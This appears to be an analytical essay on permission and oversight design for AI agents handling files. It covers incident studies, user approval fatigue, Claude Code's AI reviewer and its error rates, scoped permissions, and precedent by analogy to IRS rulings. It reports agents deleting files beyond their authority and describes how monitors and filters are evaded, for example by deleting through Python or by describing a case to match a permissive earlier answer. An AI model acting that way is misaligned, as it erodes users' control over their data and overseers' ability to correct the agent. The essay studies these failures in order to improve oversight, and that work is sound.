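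*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) is a study of the damage that can follow. The researchers collected 290 public reports, dated February 2024 to March 2026, of agents misusing their access to files. Most came from software bug trackers. Of the 290 reports, 158 described confirmed harm, and the rest described demonstrated attacks or weaknesses. The researchers labelled 100 reports by hand, had an AI agent label all 290, and then reviewed the agent's labels.

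The way people reviewed actions contributed to 105 of the reports. In 80 of them, users had let actions run without a prompt, often through a setting they call "YOLO mode", because they would otherwise have had to answer hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, the prompt didn't show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it lets the agent run everything in the script. One user turned off delete protection so that an agent could clean up duplicate files, and the agent later deleted 90 percent of the project.

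In 40 percent of the cases where the reports showed whether the user could recover, some of the loss was permanent. The harm can therefore be permanent when nobody is really reviewing, but the figure doesn't measure how often agents destroy files, because people are more likely to post about a disaster than about a harmless mistake.

Software practitioners describe the same habits. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 of them and then surveyed 115, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Only 47.7 percent said they read requests carefully. A third had become less careful over time, and 20.6 percent approved by default. One interviewee complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something".

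Most of them (76.6 percent) said they looked harder at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, but they probably overstate their own diligence.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of the coding agent approve 97 percent of its permission prompts, up from 93 percent in an earlier Anthropic report. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts bypassed. In an earlier Anthropic study, covered by the technology news site The Decoder, new users let about 20 percent of sessions run with full automatic approval, and that share grew with experience.

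Users could approve 97 percent of permission prompts and still be careful, because nearly all the prompts may be for harmless actions. To test how careful users are, Anthropic had a research vendor give 1,053 paid testers a coding job and replace one permission prompt in each session with a clearly dangerous command. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not what was being measured. They caught the command only 13.6 percent of the time. The rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

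The testers weren't working on their own code, so they had less to lose than most users. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, which supports a product change it was announcing. Even so, 13.6 percent is so low that real users could catch three times as many dangerous commands and still miss most of them.

### When a tired yes is worse than not asking

If nearly every prompt is harmless, an overseer who clicks "allow" without reading is nearly always right. Nothing in their ordinary work corrects the habit, and the rate of false approvals rises.

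Suppose the records manager missed forbidden deletions as often as those testers missed dangerous commands. If the decision rule accounted for these errors, asking about the folder that has no backup and obeying the answer would be worth about −$281. Leaving the folder alone does no damage and is worth $0, so it is better. The manager's yes would add almost no protection, but the agent would treat it as permission.

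Needless questions also reduce the value of the important ones. If 50 questions about old drafts lower the manager's chance of catching a forbidden deletion from 17 to 5 percent, the later question about the contracts is worth $48 less. That loss is more than three times the $15 the question costs. An agent that counts only the minute each draft takes would overlook it.

But tiredness explains only part of the problem, because the testers missed about 83 percent of the dangerous commands even early on. Reviewers in Hossain and colleagues' experiment approved far fewer forbidden actions when they saw the user's instructions and a full log. A company therefore has to improve its questions as well as reduce their number.

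### Budgets, prices and batches

A question budget is the simplest way to reduce the number of questions. If one reviewer can carefully answer 30 questions an hour, 50 agents can each ask roughly five in an eight-hour day. Models kept most of their performance under a tight limit in Zhang's experiment, but an agent can run out of questions before it reaches the contracts.

A price is more flexible, because an agent can still ask when the stakes justify it. The price should include the delay that a question causes for everyone else. With one reviewer and 48 questions an hour, an extra question waits five minutes and adds about 20 minutes to the combined wait of the other questions. An agent that considers only its own wait will therefore ask too often. The company could publish a price that rises with the backlog, and each agent could use it as the cost of asking in the decision rule.

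This works only if the agent responds to the price. Unlike a taxpayer, who loses $43,700, an agent loses nothing unless its training or software makes the price affect its decisions. Rajput and Vogelstein's method, which raised the penalty when a model asked more than its target, is one way to do that, but it sets the model's habits during training and can't adjust to today's queue.

Prices can also repeat the unfairness to small taxpayers. A department whose clean-up would save $100 would find it harder to justify an $80 question than a department that would save $10,000, even if the first department's files matter more to the people they describe. The IRS charges people with lower incomes less. A company could give every department a few free questions, though too many would bring back the queue.

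Batching gives the reviewer several questions at once, so the reviewer only has to understand the situation once. It suits the 409 contracts, which all raise the same question. It would suit a mixture of drafts, invoices and contracts much less, because the reviewer could approve the contracts along with the drafts in one click. The IRS guards against this by requiring taxpayers who want the reduced fee for identical rulings to state exactly where their requests differ. Batching also delays the earliest question until the last one is ready, so the agent needs other work in the meantime.

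### Plans and lists

People seem to engage more with plans than with single steps. Claude Code users reject 39 percent of plans but only 3 percent of individual permission requests. The plan rejections show that users are reading the plans and are willing to say no. They don't measure how much danger users catch, because many of them probably concern a poor approach and not a forbidden action.

A plan saves many prompts, but the agent may write it before finding the contracts. Intermediate checkpoints would help, and Salerno and colleagues cite an experiment in which 48 participants preferred them to a single confirmation at the end. For the clean-up, a sensible checkpoint would be after the agent lists the files and before it deletes any.

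Published lists, such as the IRS's list of automatic accounting changes, can remove questions from the queue. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes another list, of actions that never need approval, such as reading files, searching text and editing files inside the project. Edits are on the list because version control, which keeps earlier versions of files, lets people review them afterwards.

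This kind of list means the agent can go ahead, whereas a no-rule list means no answer is coming. A company needs both, and should keep them separate so that an agent doesn't mistake "we won't answer this" for "you don't need to ask".

The danger is that people write the lists too broadly. By June 2026, almost half of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that let some shell commands run without a prompt. About 5 percent of users allowed any command, and another 43 percent allowed programs such as Python, which can do practically anything. Wang and colleagues point out that "always allow" buttons widen an agent's permissions but provide no way to narrow them again.

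Lists of commands are also easy to get around. A filter that blocks the usual delete command won't stop an agent that deletes the same file through a short Python program. Filters that checked a command's wording instead of its effect were a factor in 52 of the reports that Zhong and colleagues collected. It is safer to list effects, such as "may delete duplicates that have a tested backup".

### Making mistakes reversible

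An agent can also ask fewer questions if it can undo its mistakes. Zhong and colleagues built a file system, YoloFS, that leaves the original files unchanged until the user accepts the agent's changes. Meanwhile, the agent works as if its changes were real. The system takes a snapshot after each command and shows the agent what changed, so the agent can return to an earlier state.

The researchers tested the system on 11 tasks in which a command had a hidden destructive side effect. The agents noticed and reversed the damage in eight. In the other three, the changes looked to the agent like part of the job, but the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99 percent of the time, the same as without the system, and interrupted people less.

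For the contracts folder, this would turn a $2,000 mistake into a small one, at least until somebody accepts the changes. The manager would still have to review the list of deleted files at the end, and a careless click then would do as much harm as one earlier. The company also wouldn't save on storage until the deletion is final.

YoloFS can't take back a leaked password, so it prompts the user before an agent reads sensitive files. It also can't recall an email or reverse a payment.

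Ordinary sandboxes, which confine an agent to certain files, can block legitimate work while leaving the files inside unprotected. Repeated requests to act outside the sandbox also lead users to switch it off. Sandboxes poorly suited to the work contributed to 41 of the 290 reports.

### AI reviewers that answer first

An AI reviewer can read every request without getting tired. In Claude Code's auto mode, a separate model checks actions that aren't on the safe list and blocks those that look dangerous or go beyond what the user authorised. Anthropic began making this the default for individual and team plans in August 2026. Four months earlier, Wang and colleagues found that none of 21 agent systems relied on a model alone to determine whether an action was safe.

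Anthropic has published several error rates, though they come from different versions of the reviewer.

| Test | Number of cases | Error rate |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous commands shown to the paid testers | 1,053 | Missed 11% |
| Real actions in which Claude overstepped its user's wishes | 52 | Missed 17% |
| Artificial attempts to leak data | 1,000 | Missed 5.7% |
| Harmless actions by agents working for Anthropic staff | 10,000 | Blocked 0.4% |

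The AI reviewer blocked 800 of the testers' commands that the person had approved, while people caught only six that the AI had allowed. Its blocking rate didn't fall as sessions grew longer. Anthropic also examined real sessions that its safety systems had flagged, and found serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly asked for in 6.3 percent of those with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This comparison is weaker because users chose their own mode and may have used manual approval for riskier work.

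The 17 percent figure is probably the most relevant to an ambiguous action, although it rests on only 52 cases. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer recognized the danger but wrongly concluded that the user had consented. For example, a user who said "Clean up the PR" (a set of proposed code changes) hadn't agreed to overwrite the project's history. "Clear out old files" could be misread in the same way.

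The reviewer can be stricter, but it then blocks more harmless actions. It first runs a quick filter that errs toward blocking, then a slower check of whatever the filter stops. The filter alone missed 6.6 percent of the real oversteps and blocked 8.5 percent of harmless actions. Adding the slower check reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised misses to 17 percent.

The better setting depends on whether the agent can undo the action. If those rates held for the contracts folder and the reviewer cost nothing, the strict filter would be worth about $47 without a backup, and the full two-stage check about $12. With a backup, the strict filter would be worth about $73 and the full check about $78. A company could therefore use the strict filter only for irreversible actions.

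It could also send what the AI blocks to one person. Suppose one in 100 of the 600 hourly requests is forbidden. The two-stage reviewer would send the person about seven requests an hour, leaving eight minutes for each, but it would let through about one forbidden action every hour. The strict filter would let through one every two and a half hours, but it would send the person about 56 requests an hour. That would keep the person as rushed as before, which is another reason to save the strict filter for actions the agent can't undo.

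Claude Code usually sends a blocked action back to the agent, which looks for a safer approach or asks the user. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. This saves people's time, but 20 attempts is a lot to allow an agent that is trying to delete something it shouldn't.

Wang and colleagues object that an attacker who can mislead an agent may be able to mislead the model that checks it. Anthropic's reviewer therefore sees only the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, not the web pages and files the agent has read or the agent's own explanations, which could sway it with slanted wording. In a test by the safety company Apollo Research, the reviewer's miss rate on artificial attacks fell from 12 to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened it.

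The same restriction makes such a reviewer a poor judge of the retention policy. It can't see the contracts' end dates or the policy's wording unless they appear in the user's messages or in the commands. A company could build a reviewer that does see them, but would then have to protect it against misleading files and measure its errors on questions about policy, which none of the published rates cover.

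The company would also have to decide whether it is bound by an AI reviewer's approval. In auto mode, approval means only that the software didn't block the action, and Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves. If a folder has no backup, the AI reviewer can usefully block the deletion and send the request to the records manager, who has the authority to approve it.

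## When one answer should govern later cases

A company whose agents keep finding folders of expired contracts has to decide which later folders the records manager's answer about the first one should cover. US tax law formally forbids applying a letter ruling to other cases, but often allows it in practice.

### How American rulings became public

The IRS kept its letter rulings private until the mid-1970s. As Givati recounts, it then lost two freedom-of-information cases, and Congress responded by adding a section to the tax code. Since 1977 the IRS has released its rulings every week, about three months after issuing them.

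The Internal Revenue Code's *§ 6110* requires the IRS to delete names, other identifying details and trade secrets before it releases a ruling. A taxpayer who wants more kept out has 60 days to go to court. Anyone may ask in writing for the background file, which includes the taxpayer's original request. If an outsider contacted the IRS about the ruling, the public copy must state that person's category. A court can order the IRS to reveal the taxpayer's name if there is evidence of impropriety or undue influence. Readers can therefore check the reasoning and have some chance of finding out whether anyone improperly influenced the ruling.

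The same section provides that a ruling "may not be used or cited as precedent". The IRS has repeated this warning above its online list of rulings. The ban applies even to the taxpayer who got the ruling. Under the IRS procedure, a ruling on one transaction does not cover a similar transaction by the same company, in that year or any other.

When the agency wants an answer to apply to everyone, it publishes a *revenue ruling*, which sets out the key facts and the conclusion, in its weekly bulletin. Taxpayers and IRS staff may use revenue rulings as precedents if their own facts are substantially the same. Some revenue rulings are based on letter rulings, but only after someone has decided that an answer written for one taxpayer is fit for all taxpayers.

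Lawyers cite letter rulings anyway, as Givati notes, and some courts accept them. The Supreme Court observed in 1962 that a ruling issued to someone else shows how the IRS interprets the law. In 1995 a federal appeals court used one as evidence of how the agency treated tuition remissions, because no regulation dealt with them directly. Other courts refuse to consider letter rulings. The IRS also has a duty to treat taxpayers in the same position alike, so it may have to give a company the same favourable ruling it gave a competitor.

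This informal precedent gives the IRS a reason to be stricter in a ruling than in an audit. In Givati's $100,000 deal, the IRS collects $60,000 less tax under the reading of the law that favours the taxpayer. If it accepts that reading in a ruling and 20 other companies follow, it gives up another $1.2 million. Givati argues from the agency's incentives and does not measure whether rulings are in fact stricter than audits.

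A records manager has no revenue to protect but could hesitate for a similar reason. Suppose the manager is sure that this folder is safe to delete, but thinks that one in ten of the folders that agents would treat as similar contains protected contracts. None of the folders has a backup. At the earlier figures of $100 saved per safe deletion and $2,000 lost per wrong one, approving this folder saves $100, but approving all of them loses an average of $110 per folder. If every answer automatically became a precedent, the manager would have to refuse a safe deletion to protect other files. It is better to let the manager approve one folder and decide separately whether the answer should apply to others.

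### What happens when rulings stay secret

An authority could also avoid setting precedents by keeping its answers secret. In November 2014, the International Consortium of Investigative Journalists published leaked tax rulings that Luxembourg had given to more than 300 companies. Many of the rulings approved arrangements that moved profits into Luxembourg and left them almost untaxed. Other governments had lost tax because of rulings they had never seen, and competitors couldn't ask for the same treatment because they didn't know about it.

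The European Commission was already investigating several countries' rulings under EU state aid rules, which stop governments from distorting competition by favouring particular companies. Its two best-known cases had different outcomes.

In 2015 the Commission decided that a Luxembourg tax ruling had let a Fiat finance company understate its taxable profit, and ordered Luxembourg to recover €20 million to €30 million. A lower EU court agreed, but the Court of Justice annulled the decision in November 2022. The Commission had judged the ruling by its own version of the principle that related companies should deal with each other at market prices, when it should have used Luxembourg's tax law.

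In 2016 the Commission ordered Ireland to recover up to €13 billion from Apple because of tax rulings Ireland had issued in 1991 and 2007. The lower court annulled that order in 2020, but the Court of Justice reinstated it in a final judgment in September 2024. The Court of Justice agreed with the Commission that Ireland had attributed too little profit to the Irish branches of two Apple companies.

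In both cases, secrecy mattered because it let rulings stand for years before anyone outside could challenge them, though it wasn't itself the legal offence. A reviewer also needs the right standard, as the Fiat judgment shows. Someone auditing a records manager's answers should compare them with the company's retention policy, not the policy the auditor would have preferred.

EU countries have exchanged information about their cross-border tax rulings since 2017, but don't publish it. A company could do something similar by keeping an internal log of each question, answer and reason, with customers' names removed. The finance department would then notice if the sales department's agents were getting permission for deletions that its own agents weren't.

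Such a log would also show agents which descriptions had led to approval. An agent seeking approval could pick the most permissive answer and describe its own folder to match. An agent that relies on an earlier answer should therefore have to cite it, so that software or a reviewer can compare the facts of the two cases.

### How often a question must recur to justify a rule

In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) asked when lawmakers should settle a question before people act and when they should leave it to a court afterwards. A 55-mile-an-hour speed limit is a *rule* because lawmakers set the limit in advance, while a ban on driving at an excessive speed is a *standard* because a judge decides later what counted as excessive.

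A rule takes more effort to write than a standard, since somebody has to work out the right limit, but less effort each time a driver or judge applies it. Writing a rule therefore saves effort when the same situation comes up often. If situations are rare or all different, most of the effort spent on a rule is wasted.

Pre-clearance without precedent falls between a rule and a standard. The agent gets an answer before it acts, as it would under a rule, but the manager has to work out the answer again for every folder, as a judge would under a standard.

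Suppose answering a question about one folder costs $15, having the manager and a lawyer write a rule about expired contracts costs $600, and applying the rule costs $1 per folder. The rule becomes cheaper at 43 folders. If agents work more cautiously, applying the rule to clear cases and asking about one folder in ten, the break-even point rises only to 48.

| Folders | Answering every question | Rule for all folders | Rule, with questions about one in ten |
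|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $150 | $610 | $625 |
| 50 | $750 | $650 | $725 |
| 500 | $7,500 | $1,100 | $1,850 |

These figures leave out the cost of mistakes, which also grows with the number of folders. The rule saves $14 per folder compared with asking. If deleting a folder the manager would have kept costs $2,000, the rule becomes more expensive than asking once it makes that mistake on more than 0.7 percent of folders, however many there are. If a backup reduces the cost of a mistake to $50, the limit is 28 percent.

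The more cases a rule will govern, the more care is justified in writing it. If extra research would cut the rate of wrongful deletions from 2 percent to 0.5 percent, it would save an average of $15,000 across 500 folders without backups, but only $300 across ten such folders.

A company often can't predict how many such folders its agents will find. It could answer questions one at a time until they have cost about as much as a rule would, which takes 43 questions in this example, and then write the rule. It would never spend more than about twice what it would have spent if it had known the number in advance, and it would have 43 real cases to base the rule on. Kaplow pointed out that precedent works similarly, because once courts follow the first decision under a standard, the standard becomes more like a rule.

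A written rule can also protect the contracts when the agent doesn't recognize that a deletion is questionable, because software can apply the rule to every deletion. Pre-clearance works only if the agent notices its doubt and asks, which many models fail to do.

### Permissions that agents remember

Many agents have an "always allow" button that applies one answer to later requests. The button usually covers a whole tool, so it can allow more than the user intended. Someone who clicks it to let an agent search a project folder may also be letting it search the entire computer, because both searches use the same tool.

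Li, Khabra and colleagues (2026), in *Options, Not Clicks*, built a program called ConLeash that remembers a narrower yes. It sits between an agent and its tools, and describes each action by which resources it touches, where the output goes, how sensitive the data is and what effect the action has. When a user approves a search, ConLeash asks whether the approval should cover only that file, its folder or a wider area. A later action goes ahead without a question only if

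*φ* ⊑ *φ*′,

where *φ* describes the new action, *φ*′ describes something the user has approved, and ⊑ means that the new action is no broader on any of the four counts. Permission to search the sales folder therefore doesn't cover searching the home directory or deleting files in the sales folder. Users can also write prohibitions, such as "never send files outside the project folder", which no approval overrides.

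Sixteen people each did three tasks with ConLeash and three with ordinary buttons to allow, deny or always allow a tool. They chose a lasting permission in 46.3 percent of their decisions with ConLeash and 13.3 percent with the buttons. Under ConLeash, permissions they had already granted covered 41.9 percent of the agents' tool calls, so those calls needed no new question. Fifteen people preferred ConLeash and one had no preference.

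People evidently grant lasting permissions more readily when they can see the limits. It is less clear whether they choose good limits, because the counts don't show how many permissions covered something the person would have refused. Before the study, 13 of the 16 participants said they used "always allow" just to get rid of prompts, and some may have treated the new options the same way.

Li and colleagues also replayed 50 real work sessions from six developers. By the researchers' definition, 291 of the 1,435 tool calls went beyond what the user had approved. ConLeash caught 278 of them, Claude Code's auto mode caught six, and ordinary "always allow" permissions caught none. The comparison favours ConLeash because the researchers built it around the same definition, while auto mode checks for dangerous actions and doesn't track what the user has agreed to. Still, the results show that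 auto mode can miss actions the user hasn't approved. In one session, it let an agent working on one project delete a folder from another, treating the deletion as a routine file operation.

ConLeash would handle the contracts less well. Its four features can express "delete files in this folder" but probably not "delete contracts that ended more than seven years ago and were never renewed". It had similar trouble with a ban on adding outsiders to calendar events, because it couldn't distinguish outside email addresses from internal ones. It also can't record that a permission is only for today. A company would need to add such conditions itself, ideally by having software read end dates from the customer database.

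### Whether different models read one answer alike

A precedent written in words still needs someone to interpret it. If the manager says agents may delete "expired customer contracts with no continuing relevance", two agents may disagree about which contracts are still relevant.

*Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* measured how common such disagreements can be. The researchers turned principles that Anthropic had published for its Claude models into 56 rules, then asked five open models whether the responses in 1,000 real chatbot conversations complied with each rule. For 20 of the rules, at least one model disagreed with the others in more than half of the conversations. For two rules, including one that requires a response to show a desire only for humanity's benefit, this happened in more than 85 percent of conversations.

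The researchers then took the five most disputed rules and 5,000 conversations, and told all five models to follow the same interpretive strategy. They tried twelve strategies: a narrow reading of the rule, a broad reading, and ten based on finer conventions that judges use. They measured disagreement by entropy, which for yes-or-no answers is 0 bits when all five models agree, 0.72 when one dissents, and 0.97 when they split three to two.

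Disagreement was at or near its highest when the models had no guidance. Many strategies for guiding them helped with a rule against making unsupported assumptions about the user, but only a few helped with the rule about humanity's benefit.

The models were fairly old, and they judged chat responses, not proposed actions. Many of the principles were also vaguer than a typical retention policy. The results are therefore weak evidence of how often current agents would disagree about contracts, but they suggest that a manager who gives an answer should also explain how to interpret it.

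Without guidance, all five models leaned towards broad readings on average. That would be fairly safe in a retention policy, where reading "customer records" broadly protects more files, but dangerous in a permission to delete files, where an agent that reads "expired contracts" broadly would delete more of them. The manager could tell agents to read prohibitions broadly and permissions narrowly.

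Five models that follow the same strategy may also agree on a reading the manager would reject. Using a single model for the whole fleet would probably remove most of the disagreement, but the company would also lose the warning that disagreement provides. It could have a different model apply each standing permission to a sample of folders, then send the manager any folders on which the models disagree.

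### Teaching by cases

The manager could give agents a collection of decided cases instead of writing a better rule. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* describes how researchers at the University of Washington began building such a collection for AI models. They took legal questions from an online forum and asked legal experts which facts affected how an AI should respond, such as where the user lived or whether a vulnerable person was involved. A language model then wrote new versions of each case with those facts changed, and members of the public judged the results. When the essay was written, the researchers had not yet used the collection to train a model.

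People can often agree on a case without agreeing on the principle behind it, which makes the case easier to settle but harder to extend to later ones. The records manager may want to delete a contract from 2009 because the policy allows it, and a company lawyer because it is too old to matter in court. If the next contract is from 2017, their reasons may lead to different answers.

The essay takes a more basic objection from the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, that any two cases are alike and unlike in countless ways. A supplier contract resembles a customer contract in format, age and location, so an agent may conclude that the same answer applies to both. The agent cannot tell from the first case that the kind of contract matters more than those similarities. The essay criticises the Washington method for leaving the choice of relevant facts to experts, and favours public deliberation instead.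 This criticism carries less weight in a company, where the manager has the authority to say which facts matter.

The manager could do this by also deciding a few variations on the question when first answering it. Suppose the original answer allows the agent to delete a customer contract that ended eight years ago and was never renewed.

| What changes | The manager's answer | What agents can learn |
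|---|---|---|
| The contract ended six years ago | No | The seven-year limit is firm |
| The contract is in German | Yes | Language doesn't matter |
| The customer still places orders | Ask each time | Recent business may matter |
| The customer has threatened to sue | No | A dispute overrides age |
| It is a supplier contract | Ask the legal department | The manager's authority ends here |

The IRS would refuse to answer hypothetical questions like these, but a manager can safely answer them if they all come in one request. Answering five extra questions may take ten minutes, but the answers show the limits of the permission much more clearly than a single yes does.

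### A wrong answer in a thousand copies

Suppose 1,000 agents each find one folder without a backup. Each time the manager makes a decision, there is a 5 percent chance of wrongly allowing deletion, and each wrong deletion costs $2,000. If the manager considers each folder separately and the mistakes are unrelated, about 50 deletions will be wrong, costing about $100,000. If one answer covers every folder, it has a 95 percent chance of causing no mistakes and a 5 percent chance of causing 1,000, which would cost $2 million. The average loss is the same, but the single answer could bankrupt a company that can absorb 50 mistakes.

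Copies of one model following the same bad instruction are likely to miss the same warning signs, and they could finish before anyone looks at the log. A thousand employees would work more slowly, and some would probably object.

Publishing the permission helps only if someone can object before the agents act. The company could post each new standing permission for a week before it takes effect, so that its lawyers have time to notice that the policy protects expired contracts. A limit on the number of uses works better than an expiry date, since the agents could do all the damage on the first day. If the permission lapses after 20 folders, the company can lose at most $40,000 before the manager has to review it again.

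Reviewing a sample is the obvious further check, but it takes a surprising amount of work when mistakes are expensive. If a permission wrongly allows a share *e* of deletions, the chance that a reviewer checks *n* random folders and finds nothing wrong is

(1 − *e*)ⁿ.

Without a backup, the rule in the earlier example stopped being worthwhile once *e* exceeded 0.7 percent. To be 95 percent confident that *e* is below that limit, the reviewer would have to check about 430 folders and find no mistakes. With a backup, the limit was 28 percent, and checking ten folders without finding a mistake would be enough. Showing that a standing permission is safe for irreversible deletions can take nearly as much work as answering the questions one by one. It makes more sense to keep copies of the deleted contracts for 90 days and grant the permission on that condition.

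### A class that stretches

A permission can also grow through small steps that each look reasonable. An agent with permission to delete contracts that ended more than seven years ago might delete one that ended six years and eleven months ago, then a supplier contract of the same age, then an employment contract. Li and colleagues call the gradual growth of permissions beyond what the user intended "consent erosion".

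If an agent extends a manager's decision in ten steps, and the manager would accept each step with 95 percent probability given the one before, the chance that the manager would accept all ten is about 60 percent. The agent should therefore compare each new case with the manager's original decision, not with its own latest extension of it. The IRS avoids this problem by refusing to extend a letter ruling even to the same company's next similar deal.

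Courts stretch precedents to cover new cases, and this is partly how the law adapts. But a lawyer on the other side usually argues against the extension, and a higher court can reverse it. When an agent decides for itself that a supplier contract is close enough to an earlier case, nobody argues the other side and there is no appeal process.

Asking a person about each extension is safer but doesn't fully solve the problem. ConLeash prompts the user before widening a permission, but the user can approve ten small extensions without considering their combined size. The prompt should show the original permission next to everything it would now cover. A published log helps in the same way if it links each extension to the answer it came from. Expiry is particularly useful because it returns the permission to its original size, and the manager then has to approve the wider version as a whole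 or give it up.

### When the overseer changes

The manager who allowed the deletions may leave, and the successor may read the policy more strictly. If every answer expired when the person who gave it left, agents would have to ask everything again, but if answers never expired, the new manager would be responsible for decisions they might never have made.

According to *Alignment as Jurisprudence*, a system of precedent matters most when it makes judges follow decisions they disagree with. An IRS letter ruling is less binding than that. It comes from the agency, so it stays in force after the official who signed it leaves, but the agency can revoke it when its views change. The IRS procedure lists the events that can end a ruling on a continuing activity, which include a letter to the taxpayer, new legislation, a Supreme Court decision and a final regulation, but not a proposed regulation.

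A company could adopt much the same approach. The manager's answer would remain in force under a successor, who could withdraw it for future deletions. A draft of a new retention policy would not affect existing permissions, but once the company adopted the policy, software would suspend each permission based on the old wording until someone confirmed it.

When an answer is withdrawn, every agent that relies on it has to find out. Zhou and Zhang warn that a helper agent may keep working after the agent that assigned its task has changed plans, and that a message may still be waiting to be sent after its approval has ended. Agents should therefore check the permission in a shared record just before each deletion, instead of keeping their own copy.

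The same survey describes a system called VERA, which keeps a shared agent accessible after one person withdraws authorisation, provided that an independent chain of authorisation remains. This rule is sensible for access, because one department shouldn't be able to cut off another, but applying it to interpretations of a policy would be a mistake. If the new manager decides that expired contracts are protected, the agent should stop deleting them, even if a different manager approved the deletions earlier.

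Publishing the answers lets a new manager see which ones they have inherited. Setting an expiry date for each answer makes the manager decide whether to keep it, which adds a question or two a year. A review is most useful soon after the manager arrives, starting with the permissions that agents use most and whose effects nobody can undo.
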